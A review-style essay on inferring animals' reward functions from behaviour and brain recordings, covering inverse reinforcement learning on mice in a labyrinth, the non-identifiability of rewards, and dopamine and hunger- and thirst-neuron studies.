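Much of the later work uses a single set of recordings, which Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. Their labyrinth branches six times between the entrance and each of 64 dead ends, which together with the 63 junctions make 127 places. Twenty mice each spent one night in a cage with a tunnel to the labyrinth, and the team filmed them in the dark for seven hours without training or handling them. Ten had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only at a port in one of the dead ends, which gave one drop, then nothing for 90 seconds. The other ten had water in the cage and none in the labyrinth. The team left one of these out of the analysis because it hardly entered the labyrinth.

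All ten thirsty mice found the port within about half an hour. After roughly ten drinks they had largely learned the route, and late in the night about three quarters of their runs from the entrance to the port had no wrong turns.

Even so, the thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the labyrinth exploring, and those with water in the cage spent 95%. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that patrolling is rewarding in itself. But they also found that much of it follows simple turning rules. The mice tended to keep going instead of turning back, to alternate left and right turns, and to take a side branch instead of going straight on. A simulated mouse that had these tendencies but no goals and no memory of the labyrinth explored about 87% as efficiently as the real ones.

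The turning rules also explain an apparent preference for particular places. The real mice visited dead ends at the edge of the labyrinth 2.2 times as often as those near the middle, and simulated mice visited them 1.97 times as often. Inverse reinforcement learning with a reward for each place could attribute those visits to a liking for the edge, even though most of the pattern might come from how the mice turn.

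Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, used these recordings to infer rewards that change during a visit. Earlier methods assumed a fixed reward function, which suits a robot better than an animal that gets tired or drinks its fill. Their model builds the reward from a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every place in the labyrinth:

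rₜ(s) = α₁,ₜ u₁(s) + α₂,ₜ u₂(s) + …

Here u₁ and u₂ are the maps, and the weights α₁,ₜ and α₂,ₜ set how much each map counts at time t. The weights can change only slowly. The computer adjusts the maps and the weights in turn until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

From 200 visits by the thirsty mice, the researchers found two reward maps, one with a large reward at the water port and a "home" map with a large reward at the exit to the cage. Water mattered most at the start of a visit, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding. From 207 visits by the mice with water in their cage, they again found a home map, but the other map had rewards spread over much of the labyrinth and a strongly negative one at the exit, so they named it "explore". For these mice, the port's location was about as rewarding as an average location. For both groups, the model was much better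 than fixed-reward methods at predicting visits it had not been fitted to.

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the falling reward for water to satiation and fatigue, but six seconds is very little time for either to set in. A simpler explanation is that the port gives nothing for 90 seconds after each drop, so even a thirsty mouse would have no reason to stay. The model's states record where the mouse is but not whether the port is ready, so the model can account for the mouse's departure only by lowering the reward for water.

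The difference between the two groups also has two possible explanations. The mice with water in the cage never found any at the port, so they may have ignored it because they weren't thirsty or because they didn't know the port could supply water. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by letting a thirsty mouse learn where the port is and then giving it all the water it wants before its next visit. If the inferred reward at the port disappeared, thirst would explain the difference.

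The researchers probably found no explore map for thirsty mice because of how they selected the data. They used a clustering program to pick out visits with similar routes, although these mice spent most of their time in the labyrinth exploring.

### Goals that switch

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a mouse switches abruptly between a small number of "intentions", such as wanting water or wanting to go home, each with its own reward function. Its algorithm divides the recording into segments and infers a reward function for each intention. It predicted the labyrinth mice's behaviour better than the gradual model did, which favours abrupt switching. But it also calculated the rewards differently, and in a simulated test this method did better even with one fixed intention, so the improvement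 may not be due to switching alone.

In that model, the chance of a switch depends only on the current intention, but a real mouse is presumably more likely to leave for home after it has drunk or taken several wrong turns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) introduced SWIRL, a method that lets both the switches and the rewards depend on what the animal has recently done. It treats each recent sequence of places as a separate state. Even a history of two places turns the labyrinth's 127 states into 127² = 16,129, so in practice the history has to be short.

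*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaced this fixed history with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the visit and estimates at each step how likely each intention is. The model, PRISM, found three intentions in 238 sequences of 500 steps from the ten thirsty mice. One led to the water port, another led to the entrance, and the third, which the researchers identify with exploring, had no single destination. SWIRL had found the same three. So exploring does show up in thirsty mice when the data include long stretches of their behaviour.

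PRISM scored a log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out sequences, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for PRISM with a single intention. If these are natural logarithms averaged over moves, the models assigned typical probabilities of 52%, 48% and 42%, respectively, to the moves the mice made.

The gain over SWIRL may be smaller than it looks, because PRISM's network uses the mouse's current move to estimate its current intention. If the test used the same estimates, the probability the model assigned to each move depended partly on the move itself. A fairer test would give the network only the earlier moves.

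Sheng and colleagues also chose the number of intentions. PRISM's predictions kept improving up to six intentions, the largest number tested, where the score was −0.52. They settled on three because the experiment had two obvious goals, water and home, the gains were smaller beyond three, and SWIRL's main results also used three. These are reasonable grounds for a readable summary of the behaviour, but they don't show that a mouse in a labyrinth has three drives.

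The most recent study, *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (preprint, October 2026), extends the method to hunting and learning. Jha, Shi and colleagues infer internal rewards that can either switch from moment to moment or change gradually with experience. In mice catching crickets, they found a small set of objectives that the animals switched between during a single hunt. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, they tracked how the internal rewards changed. Their models predicted actions in data not used for fitting and also generated long stretches of artificial behaviour that resembled the real animals' performance. Generating behaviour is a harder test than predicting the next step, because small mistakes soon take the simulated mouse somewhere a real mouse would not go.

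But a model can imitate an animal well with the wrong reward function. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed that, under a common assumption about the form of the reward, the imitator only needs to encounter each relevant feature of the environment as often as the original does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that matching these frequencies doesn't single out one set of rewards.

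### Checking inferred rewards against dopamine

Researchers can use a simulation to check whether a method recovers the right reward, because they know the reward they programmed. Ashwood and colleagues accurately recovered two goal maps from 200 simulated visits to a small grid. However, their simulated animal chose its actions by the same noisily rational rule that the method assumes, so the test could not show how well the method works if real mice choose differently. For a real animal, the closest substitute for a known reward is a recording from its reward circuits.

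Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) made this comparison in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using recordings of mice that wandered around an arena with no food or water. An earlier team had divided the behaviour into short units, such as sniffing and grooming, and had measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in selecting actions. Wu, Zhao and Wu analysed 159 sequences, treating each unit as a state and the choice of the next unit as an action, which gave ten states and ten actions. Since dopamine varies even when a mouse repeats the same transition, they inferred a range of possible rewards for each transition instead of a single number.

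The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine signal, so one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. The spread of the inferred rewards also resembled the spread of the dopamine signal, particularly when the researchers allowed the inferred spread to be lopsided. This match is weaker evidence than the correlation, which depended on what the method inferred from behaviour, because the researchers chose a lopsided form knowing that dopamine signals have one.

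It is encouraging that behaviour alone predicts anything about dopamine, but the correlation has more than one explanation. The method tends to assign high rewards to transitions that mice make often. If dopamine is higher during frequent transitions for some other reason, it would correlate with the inferred rewards even if it were not a reward. Many dopamine neurons appear to signal a prediction error, not the reward itself, which would lower the correlation even if the inferred rewards were right. Wu and colleagues claim only to have recovered a reward function compatible with the behaviour and their assumptions, not the one true reward function.

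### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

A better algorithm or more data would not remove all of this uncertainty. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, since no action is ever better than another. The noisily rational assumption excludes this answer, because it predicts that an animal with nothing to gain would choose at random, but many other answers remain. For example, an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*).

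A more general ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Along a path, the amount added for arriving at each state is cancelled by the next move, so the total discounted reward changes only by −Φ(s) for the starting state s. This shifts the value of every action available in s by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The noisily rational formula depends only on the differences between the actions' values, so the probability of each mistake also stays the same.

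The result in Shehab and colleagues shows how much freedom this leaves. Take any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, and write π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. Then choose any value function ν whatsoever. The reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

produces exactly that behaviour, where E[ν(s′)] is the average value of the next state. They prove it for a fixed number of steps, with a value of zero at the end, and they let the reward and the values change over time. In the labyrinth, one could pick 127 numbers at random for each time step before the end and still find rewards that fit the mice perfectly.

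Drive-reduction reward differs by a term of this kind, with Φ = −D, from a penalty of (1 − γ)D for each step that leaves the animal with drive level D, so even an animal's mistakes do not help to tell the two apart. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and a thirsty rat has a drive level of 4. It can drink, which brings the drive level to 0 permanently, or wait one step and decide again. Under drive reduction, drinking now is worth 4, and waiting one step before drinking is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Under the penalty, drinking now is worth 0, and waiting one step before drinking is worth −0.1 × 4 = −0.4. Drinking now is better by 0.4 in both cases, so a noisily rational rat that expects to make the best choice afterwards drinks about 60% of the time under either reward.

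Some studies avoid the ambiguity by restricting the form of the reward. Ashwood and colleagues state that they can recover rewards up to an added constant. They can do so because they assume that reward depends only on the mouse's location, whereas a shaping term would normally make it depend on the move as well. Applying the same restriction to the thirsty rat, with its water balance as the state, would yield a penalty for being in need, even if the rat's brain actually rewarded the fall in drive. The restriction would exclude rewards for changes in water balance before any data were collected.

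Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann extended the argument in 2018. They pointed out that behaviour results from both a reward function and a planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, but an observer sees only the behaviour. A mouse that runs straight to the water may want water and plan well, hate water and always do the opposite of what would serve it, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. If each pair of planner and reward function produces the same action in every situation, no further observation can distinguish them. They argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because some of the absurd pairs are at least as simple as the sensible one.

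The mouse that hates water is implausible, since evolution is unlikely to have produced an animal that systematically defeats its own aims. A mouse that follows a rule is more realistic. The turning tendencies in the labyrinth are such a rule, and they account for most of the efficiency of behaviour that other researchers explain by a reward for exploring. Choosing between these two explanations requires some knowledge of how mice decide, and their recorded choices cannot provide all of it.

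### Narrowing down the candidates

Watching the same animal in more than one environment removes some of the ambiguity about its rewards. An agent might move from A to B because it dislikes A or because it likes B. If an experimenter adds a third place, C, an agent that dislikes A should be as willing to go to C as to B, while one that likes B should still choose B. With animals, the experimenter can change the environment by moving the water, blocking a route or adding a new smell.

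New environments would not, however, separate drive reduction from a penalty for being in need. Both rewards depend only on the drive level before and after each step, and the difference between them remains a shaping term in every environment. Changing the discount factor would help. If γ fell to 0.5 in the example, drinking at once would still be worth 4 under drive reduction, but waiting would be worth only 2. The advantage of drinking would rise from 0.4 to 2, and the rat would drink 88% of the time instead of 60%. Under a penalty that stayed at 0.1 times the drive level, drinking would keep its advantage of 0.4 and the rat would still drink 60% of the time. But nobody can set a rat's discount factor, and making each step last longer would not be a substitute, because the rat would also spend longer in need.

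Researchers can also choose among the candidates by adding assumptions about what reward functions are like. Shehab and colleagues look for the reward function that changes the fewest times, or for one that combines the fewest features. They give an algorithm for the first criterion that provably finds the best answer in a reasonable time. Their tests used simulated grids, where such simple rewards were a natural choice, but these rewards may fit hunger and thirst less well. Under drive reduction, each sip is usually worth a little less than the one before, so if the researcher leaves the rat's water balance out of the state, the reward for water changes with every sip. Minimising the number of changes would then turn a gradual decline into a few steps, and the researcher might conclude that the rat had switched goals when it had only become less thirsty.

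Brain recordings add information that behaviour lacks, but once an animal has learned what to expect, its prediction errors cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behaviour. In the example, a rat with correct expectations has an error of 0 when it drinks and −0.4 when it waits, under both drive reduction and the penalty. If the rat expects nothing, however, its first drink produces an error of 4 under drive reduction and 0 under the penalty. The most informative recordings would therefore come from inexperienced animals, or from neurons that encode the reward itself. Most of the labyrinth studies use practised animals. Ashwood and colleagues, for instance, in effect left out about the first 25 visits of each mouse because they were not studying learning.

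### Innate drives and learned goals

Even if a method recovered the right reward function, it would not show which parts of it are innate. Sheng and colleagues describe their three intentions as aligned with known biological drives. Thirst is certainly one, but the water map peaks at one of 64 dead ends because the mice learned that water was there. The innate part of that map would be a reward for water in the mouth or a better water balance, and the model's states include neither.

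The home map is harder to interpret. A mouse might return to the cage because mice find enclosed, familiar places innately rewarding, or because the cage has bedding and food. In the second case the entrance would have a high value without being a reward, like the maze junction that leads to water. The map also depends on how researchers divide the data. If each record covers one visit and ends when the mouse goes home, a method that allows rewards to change over time will tend to assign home a higher reward towards the end.

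Of the three, exploring is the best candidate for an innate drive, because mice explored all night without any training even though they had food and water in the cage. It may not be a drive at all, depending on how much of the exploring the turning rules can explain.

An intention found by PRISM need not be a drive. Sheng and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control, and it divided these into approaching or moving away, grasping, carrying and idling. These segments were as coherent as those of the mice, but they were parts of the operators' task rather than innate drives. PRISM finds stretches of behaviour that one reward function can explain, and a learned goal produces such stretches as readily as hunger does.

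The same difficulty appears in animals. The internal rewards that Jha and colleagues inferred changed as mice learned the cued labyrinth, while the genome's contribution presumably stayed much the same. Some of the inferred reward must then be learned reward, or value that the mice had come to attach to places and cues. To isolate the innate part, an experimenter would have to see which rewards are present before an animal could have learned them, and which reappear in animals with very different upbringings. The worm study is a small version of that experiment. The worms' attraction to 20°C depended on whether they had been fed, but both groups tended to follow a constant temperature.

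## Reward signals recorded in dopamine and hypothalamic neurons

Recordings from the brain can come closer to an animal's rewards than its choices do. The best-known signal comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, many of them in a small region called the ventral tegmental area. These neurons appear to signal the reward prediction error, written δ. When an animal passes from one state to the next, the error is

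δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

It is positive if things went better than the animal expected and negative if they went worse.

Suppose a thirsty mouse hears a tone at unpredictable times and gets a drop of water, with a reward of 1, a second later. The delay is short enough to ignore discounting. On the first trial the tone has a value of 0, so the prediction error is 0 at the tone and 1 at the water. The mouse then raises the tone's value by a fraction of the error, say half. On the second trial the tone has a value of 0.5, so the error is 0.5 at the tone and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at the water. After many trials the error is 1 at the tone and 0 at the water. If the water then doesn't come, the error is −1 when it was due.

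According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the theory that dopamine signals reward prediction error goes back to a 1997 paper, which found a pattern resembling this error in dopamine neurons. In *Parallels and Overlap*, Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018) describe the signal as a brief burst of firing when an outcome is better than the animal predicted and a pause when it is worse.

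### Working backwards to the reward

Rearranging the formula gives the reward:

r = δ − γV(next) + V(now)

Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this to infer the brain's reward function without full inverse reinforcement learning. They add that a complete solution would have to handle signals that differ between neurons, depend on the animal's internal state and change over time. Each term on the right also raises its own problem.

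Nobody records δ directly. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes a dopamine recording n as

n = f(δ) + ε

where f is some function and ε is noise. The function is unlikely to be a straight line. A dopamine neuron that normally fires about five times a second can burst at 20, but it cannot fire less than not at all, so a severe disappointment may look much like a mild one. The shape of f is also easy to confuse with the shape of the reward. If a drop twice as large raises dopamine by only half as much again, the mouse may find the extra water less rewarding, as drive reduction implies, or the neurons may be approaching their limit.

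A researcher could get around this by keeping the drop the same size and varying how often it comes. If a trained mouse gets the drop after 25%, 50% or 75% of tones, the prediction errors when it comes should be 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 of the reward. The researcher could use these known ratios to recover f up to a scale factor, and then use f to interpret the responses to drops of other sizes.

V is the harder term to estimate. When a fully trained mouse gets the water, the error is 0 and no further reward follows, so the formula reduces to r = V(now). The inferred reward is then just the researcher's estimate of the tone's value, so if that estimate is 0.8 instead of 1, the inferred reward is also 0.8. In an untrained mouse, V is 0 and the measured error equals the reward. Researchers could estimate V from behaviour, but this would bring back the assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning.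 They could also try to read it from the brain. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) describes action values as stored in the connections from the cortex to the striatum, where dopamine can change them.

Summing the errors over a trial avoids some of this work. In the example, the sum is 1 on the first trial (0 + 1), on the second (0.5 + 0.5) and after training (1 + 0), because the tone's value cancels. With discounting, the same calculation gives the trial's discounted reward if the trial begins and ends in states with no value. But the total doesn't show which event supplied the reward. The trained mouse's recording is the same as it would be if the tone were rewarding in itself and the water worthless, and the two cases can be distinguished only from the early trials.

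*NeuRL* (2022) infers a reward function from the behaviour of rats, then fits a model that predicts this reward from the activity of recorded neurons. The model may help to predict a rat's behaviour from its neural activity. However, this method cannot test whether the inferred reward is correct, because the model is fitted to that reward, including any errors in it.

### The same drop in a different body

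If reward depends on bodily need, a drop of water should be less rewarding to a sated animal than to a thirsty one. *Dopamine dynamics in nucleus accumbens across reward-based learning* reports that water caused a large, fast rise in dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of dopamine neurons, when mice were thirsty, and a much smaller rise when they were sated. Licking alone doesn't explain the rise, since dopamine rose more when the mice got water than when they licked in a similar way and got nothing. The researchers could not rule out an effect of other movements, such as facial expressions.

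*Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, 2016) ruled out, in rats, the possibility that sated animals are simply less interested in everything. The researchers let rats fill up on either food or sugar solution, then measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while the rats chose between the two. Dopamine fell for whichever reward the rats had just filled up on, and after a meal of food, it rose for the sugar solution. The original pattern returned when the researchers tested the rats again in their usual hungry state.

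In the preprint *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone meant food at one port and another tone meant water at a second port. They then tested 11 mice after a night without food or a night without water. In thirsty mice, the dopamine neurons' response peaked at 8.4 standard deviations above baseline for the water tone and 4.4 for the food tone. In hungry mice, it peaked at 7.6 for the food tone and 4.6 for the water tone.

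These are responses to tones, so according to the formula they reflect a change in V and only indirectly a change in r. The mice had practised while mildly hungry and thirsty, so they might have learned what each tone was worth in each state.

Experiments with salt show that such practice isn't necessary. Laboratory animals almost never lack salt, so researchers can create a need for it that the animals have never experienced. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes how a cue for a very salty taste, which animals dislike, becomes attractive once their bodies are short of sodium. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, rats also adjust how hard they work for salt the first time they are short of sodium, before they can relearn its value. V(now) therefore cannot be a fixed number that the brain stores for each cue. A researcher who estimated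 the value of a salt cue in a healthy rat and used it for a sodium-depleted one would get the sign wrong.

Salt also provides a reward that the animal could not have learned, which the labyrinth studies lacked. Hsu and colleagues report that animals that have never encountered a concentrated salt solution drink it eagerly as soon as they are depleted of salt.

*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) found that a shortage of sodium altered how dopamine neurons respond when rats taste salt. In the preprint *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) infused weak or strong salt solution into rats' mouths and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The infusions produced appetitive behaviour only in sodium-depleted rats, and this behaviour faded only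 with the strong solution. In rats that became sated, dopamine dropped sharply just before the behaviour changed, and only after the infusions had replaced about as much sodium as depletion normally removes.

The sharpness of the drop may indicate how the drive level D depends on the deficit. Suppose a rat lacks 10 units of sodium and each infusion supplies 1. If D is the square of the deficit, the rewards decline steadily from 19 to 17, 15 and so on down to 1. If D is simply the deficit, every infusion gives a reward of 1 until the need is gone, and the next one gives −1. The recordings look more like the second case. But f could also turn a steady decline in reward into a sudden drop in dopamine, for example if the neurons respond only above some threshold. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot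 and colleagues, 2023) had already applied drive reduction to dopamine and salt, and the timing of the drop is a more specific result for such models to reproduce.

### Water in the mouth and water in the blood

Drinking rehydrates the body only after a delay. Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, looked for dopamine signals both during drinking and after that delay. They deprived mice of water overnight, gave them a bottle for five minutes, and watched individual dopamine neurons through a tiny lens in the brain. About 22% of the neurons became active as the mice licked, and 39% became active about ten minutes after the mice began to drink, when the bottle was gone.

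The delayed activity depended on rehydration. Drinking a salt solution that dehydrates the body produced the response to licking but no later increase. Water infused directly into the stomach produced the later response without drinking. After injections of water or concentrated salt, activity rose or fell as osmolality, the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood, changed. Dopamine also has a role in movement, but the mice didn't move noticeably more during the delayed response.

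Grove and colleagues then tested whether mice learn from this signal. Mice drank two solutions with different flavours. With each lick, a pump delivered an equal volume of fluid to the stomach, which was water for one flavour and saline for the other. After three days of training, the mice strongly preferred the flavour paired with water, even in a test without infusions. In another version, the mice drank for only ten minutes, and the researchers used light to silence the dopamine neurons for the next 50 minutes. Control mice learned the preference but these mice didn't, which suggests that the learning depended on dopamine neuron activity after the mice had stopped drinking.

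Grove and colleagues' 2022 experiment seemed to conflict with McFarland's finding that pigeons never learned to peck a key for water delivered to the stomach. Grove and colleagues note that earlier attempts to train animals to act for stomach infusions alone had failed. They chose flavours because flavour and rehydration normally occur together. Both results could be right, since the pigeons had only a peck, and no taste, to connect with the water.

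Part of the delayed signal may be closer to r than to δ. Adult mice have drunk water all their lives, so they should expect the water they taste to reach their blood. An infusion comes without any taste, so it should produce a larger prediction error. But similar shares of neurons responded after drinking and after infusions, and with similar strength. Alternatively, the brain may not carry a prediction over ten minutes, in which case both would have come as a surprise.

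The delay is a problem for the usual formula. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* illustrates prediction errors with a discount factor of 0.98 per step and ten steps between cue and reward, which leaves the cue with about 80% of the reward's value. If a step lasted one second, a reward ten minutes away would keep about five millionths of its value, yet the mice still learned the link between taste and rehydration. A researcher who worked backwards with one discount factor would miss that link. Grove and colleagues leave open how the brain connects the two events across the delay.

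Neurons that track blood concentration could help show whether the brain rewards a fall in need or penalises need itself, which behaviour cannot reveal. An experimenter could bring a mouse's blood to a new concentration and hold it there. Under drive reduction, the signal should return to baseline once the blood stops changing, but under a penalty it should stay altered for as long as the blood does. Existing recordings don't settle the question, because the activity lasted only about half an hour after an infusion, and the blood was still changing for part of that time as the water was absorbed. Mice that had not been deprived of water also had a positive response to the infusion, though a smaller one, whereas the original theory predicts that extra water should have been a punishment. These mice may have been slightly short of water, as animals often are.

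### Hunger neurons that fall quiet too early

If the brain represents drive level, the neurons that monitor the body's needs are the natural place to look for it. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus become more active when an animal goes without food, and stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat. Neurons in the subfornical organ, which can sense the composition of the blood, play a similar role in thirst. On the simplest reading of Hull, the activity of these neurons is the drive, and a fall in that activity is the reward.

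Hsu and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Betley and colleagues tested whether mice dislike having active hunger neurons. The experimenters used light to switch on these neurons, called AgRP neurons, while mice ate a flavoured gel without nutrients or stayed in a particular place. The mice came to avoid both the flavour and the place. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports a similar result for thirst neurons in the subfornical organ. Stimulating them makes mice drink at once and is also negatively reinforcing, which suggests that mice drink partly to end an unpleasant state.

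AgRP neurons become less active when a hungry mouse merely sees food, and thirst neurons do so within seconds of the first licks, long before the blood changes. This timing doesn't fit well with the idea that the fall in activity is the whole reward, because the mouse would then get much of the reward for finding food and have less reason to eat.

*Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* gives a partial answer by reporting that the activity of hunger neurons falls only briefly when a mouse detects food and stays low only once the mouse is sated. Suppose that seeing food lowers the activity from 10 to 4 and that it climbs back to 10 if the mouse doesn't eat. The mouse gains a reward of 6 and then loses 6, which cancels except for discounting, and only a meal makes the gain permanent. On this account, the activity combines the body's need with a forecast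 of how soon food will relieve it. A researcher who treated the activity as the drive level D would count a change in the forecast as a reward. The extra term is a form of shaping, so it would do little harm to predictions of the mouse's long-run behavior, but the researcher would wrongly place a reward at the sight of food.

Mice also keep eating after AgRP neurons go quiet. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated these neurons before giving mice food. The mice later preferred the foods and flavours that had followed the stimulation, and a single trial was enough to make them overeat one of these foods. The researchers concluded that hunger neurons leave a lasting signal that makes food more rewarding. The stimulation was unpleasant and ended before the food arrived, so relief might explain some of the preference.

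*A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues, 2026, preprint) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Stimulating AgRP neurons in mice without food present didn't raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens overall. But the stimulation greatly increased the dopamine response to food. It didn't do this for a plastic tube, and it reduced the response to cocaine. Inhibiting AgRP neurons in hungry mice weakened the dopamine response to food. So hunger can be unpleasant in itself and still make eating more rewarding.

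Hunger neurons have no direct connection to dopamine neurons. Bacharach and colleagues stimulated six pathways from the hunger neurons and found the strongest effect through another part of the hypothalamus. Stimulation also roughly halved the rate of inhibitory signals arriving at dopamine neurons, from 1.32 to 0.62 per second, which would make the dopamine neurons easier to excite. Thirst seems to work similarly. In Grove's experiments, stimulating thirst neurons in sated mice did little to dopamine neurons by itself but amplified their response to water in the stomach.

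These results suggest a reward with two parts, a penalty for being in need and a positive reward for food or water that increases with need. The positive reward resembles *Reward Bases*, where bodily need sets the weight on each type of reward, more than it resembles a fall in drive. It also depends partly on learning. When Bacharach and colleagues stimulated hunger neurons in mice and offered them an unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellet, the dopamine response was modest at first and much larger after the mice had experience with the pellet. Hunger therefore seems to amplify what the animal has learned to expect from a food. For salt, much of the expectation appears to be innate.

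Studies of learning are consistent with both parts. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* reports that briefly reducing the activity of hunger neurons helps mice learn about a place, as expected if relief from hunger is rewarding. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* cites evidence that stimulating these neurons helps mice learn where food pellets are, which fits the idea that hunger makes food worth more. Mice that had lost most of these neurons soon after birth were worse at finding food in a maze but learned normally in a water maze and in a test of fear.

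### One error or several

Calculating r from δ assumes that dopamine carries a single number. The brain might add up food, water, salt and other rewards, each weighted by current need, and broadcast one prediction error for the total. Or it might keep some rewards separate, in which case researchers could recover a reward function with several components.

*Reward Bases* is a model of the second kind. It learns a separate value for each type of reward from a separate error. For food, the error is

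δ_food = r_food + γV_food(next) − V_food(now)

The value of a cue is then a weighted sum such as w_food V_food + w_water V_water, and when the animal's needs change, only the weights have to change. This would explain how a rat can want salt the first time it is short of salt. If a cue predicts one unit of salt, its value is −1 when the weight on salt is −1, and becomes 2 as soon as the weight does. A brain that stored only −1 would have no record of why the cue was bad. Salt appetite is therefore good evidence that the brain keeps information about the type of reward somewhere, but the cortex might hold it and send dopamine neurons only the total.

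In two other kinds of model, dopamine signals vary between neurons but there is only one reward. In feature-specific models, each dopamine neuron receives the part of the value that depends on certain features of the situation, such as the animal's position or speed. Each neuron then signals a different part of the error, and the parts add up to the usual δ. In distributional models, each neuron has its own prediction. Suppose a cue leads to either 1 or 9 drops of water with equal probability. The prediction might be 3 drops for a pessimistic neuron, 5 for a neutral one and 7 for an optimistic one. If the mouse instead gets 5 drops, their errors are +2, 0 and −2. Together the neurons represent the range of possible outcomes, but all their errors are calculated from the same water reward. Differences between dopamine neurons therefore don't, by themselves, show that the brain has several rewards.

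Distributional coding and feature-specific errors complicate the inference. In the distributional example, a researcher who used the average expectation of 5 for every neuron would infer rewards of 7, 5 and 3 from the same five drops. With feature-specific errors, the researcher would have to record enough neurons to recover the whole sum.

Grove's recordings provide some of the strongest evidence for separate components. When the team infused water and liquid food into the stomach on different days, a neuron's response to one did not predict its response to the other. Responses at different stages were also unrelated, so a neuron that fired during licking was no more likely than others to fire when the water reached the blood. The stage also affected where dopamine was released. Food and water in the mouth released it in the nucleus accumbens and several other areas, nutrients in the gut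 released it mainly in the amygdala, and water in the blood released it in the ventral tegmental area. *Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states* reports that particular groups of dopamine neurons in fruit flies also take part in behaviour related to hunger and thirst.

Mamaligas and colleagues, from the same laboratories, found much less separation. In thirsty mice, 62% of 69 dopamine neurons responded to both the food tone and the water tone, as did 72% of 84 in hungry mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. This favours a common signal, at least for cues, though the correlation accounted for only 25–30% of the variation between neurons. Noise probably explains some of the rest, and separate components might too.

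The two findings are compatible if the brain uses a common signal for external cues and separate signals for events inside the body. Mamaligas and colleagues suggest something like this. The internal signals would then be more useful for recovering the reward function, because they distinguish the needs, while responses to tones would show mostly the total. Bacharach and colleagues leave both possibilities open for hunger, which might act on neurons specific to food or might give information about food more influence on neurons that respond to every reward.

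A more decisive experiment would follow the same neurons through hunger and thirst. Mamaligas and colleagues couldn't do this because their view of the neurons shifted between days. A second experiment would replace an expected reward with a different one that the animal values equally. If a mouse expects food and gets water of equal value, a single prediction error should be zero, while separate errors should be negative for food and positive for water. But dopamine neurons may also respond to surprise itself, so a response to the swap might not mean that the errors are separate. The clearest test would be to silence neurons that respond to nutrients and see whether mice stop learning about food but still learn about water.

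### Beyond the reach of behaviour

Stimulating or silencing neurons can separate processes that behavior alone does not distinguish. Bacharach and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons only while mice with active hunger neurons were approaching food. The mice ate much less but approached the food as often as before. Silencing during the first five minutes after food appeared reduced eating over the next half hour, whereas silencing from minute 10 to minute 15 did not. Inverse reinforcement learning would have attributed the smaller meals to a lower reward for food, without showing when or how the change occurred.

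Artificial stimulation can also push the brain outside its normal range. When Mamaligas and colleagues stimulated the hunger neurons of well-fed mice, the dopamine response to the food tone was about 1.5 times as large as in mice that had gone without food. This shows that hunger neurons can affect the response, but a reward function estimated from the stimulated response would exaggerate how much hungry mice care about food.

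Researchers also disagree about what dopamine signals. Alexander and Gershman (2021), in *Representation learning with reward prediction errors*, list effects with no clear connection to reward, such as dopamine's influence on how animals perceive time and the bursts of it that come before movements. They propose that prediction errors also help the brain learn how to divide the world into states. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes broader theories in which dopamine signals errors about movement and about how noticeable an event is. If these theories are right, anyone who treats the whole signal as δ will infer rewards where there were only movements or surprises.

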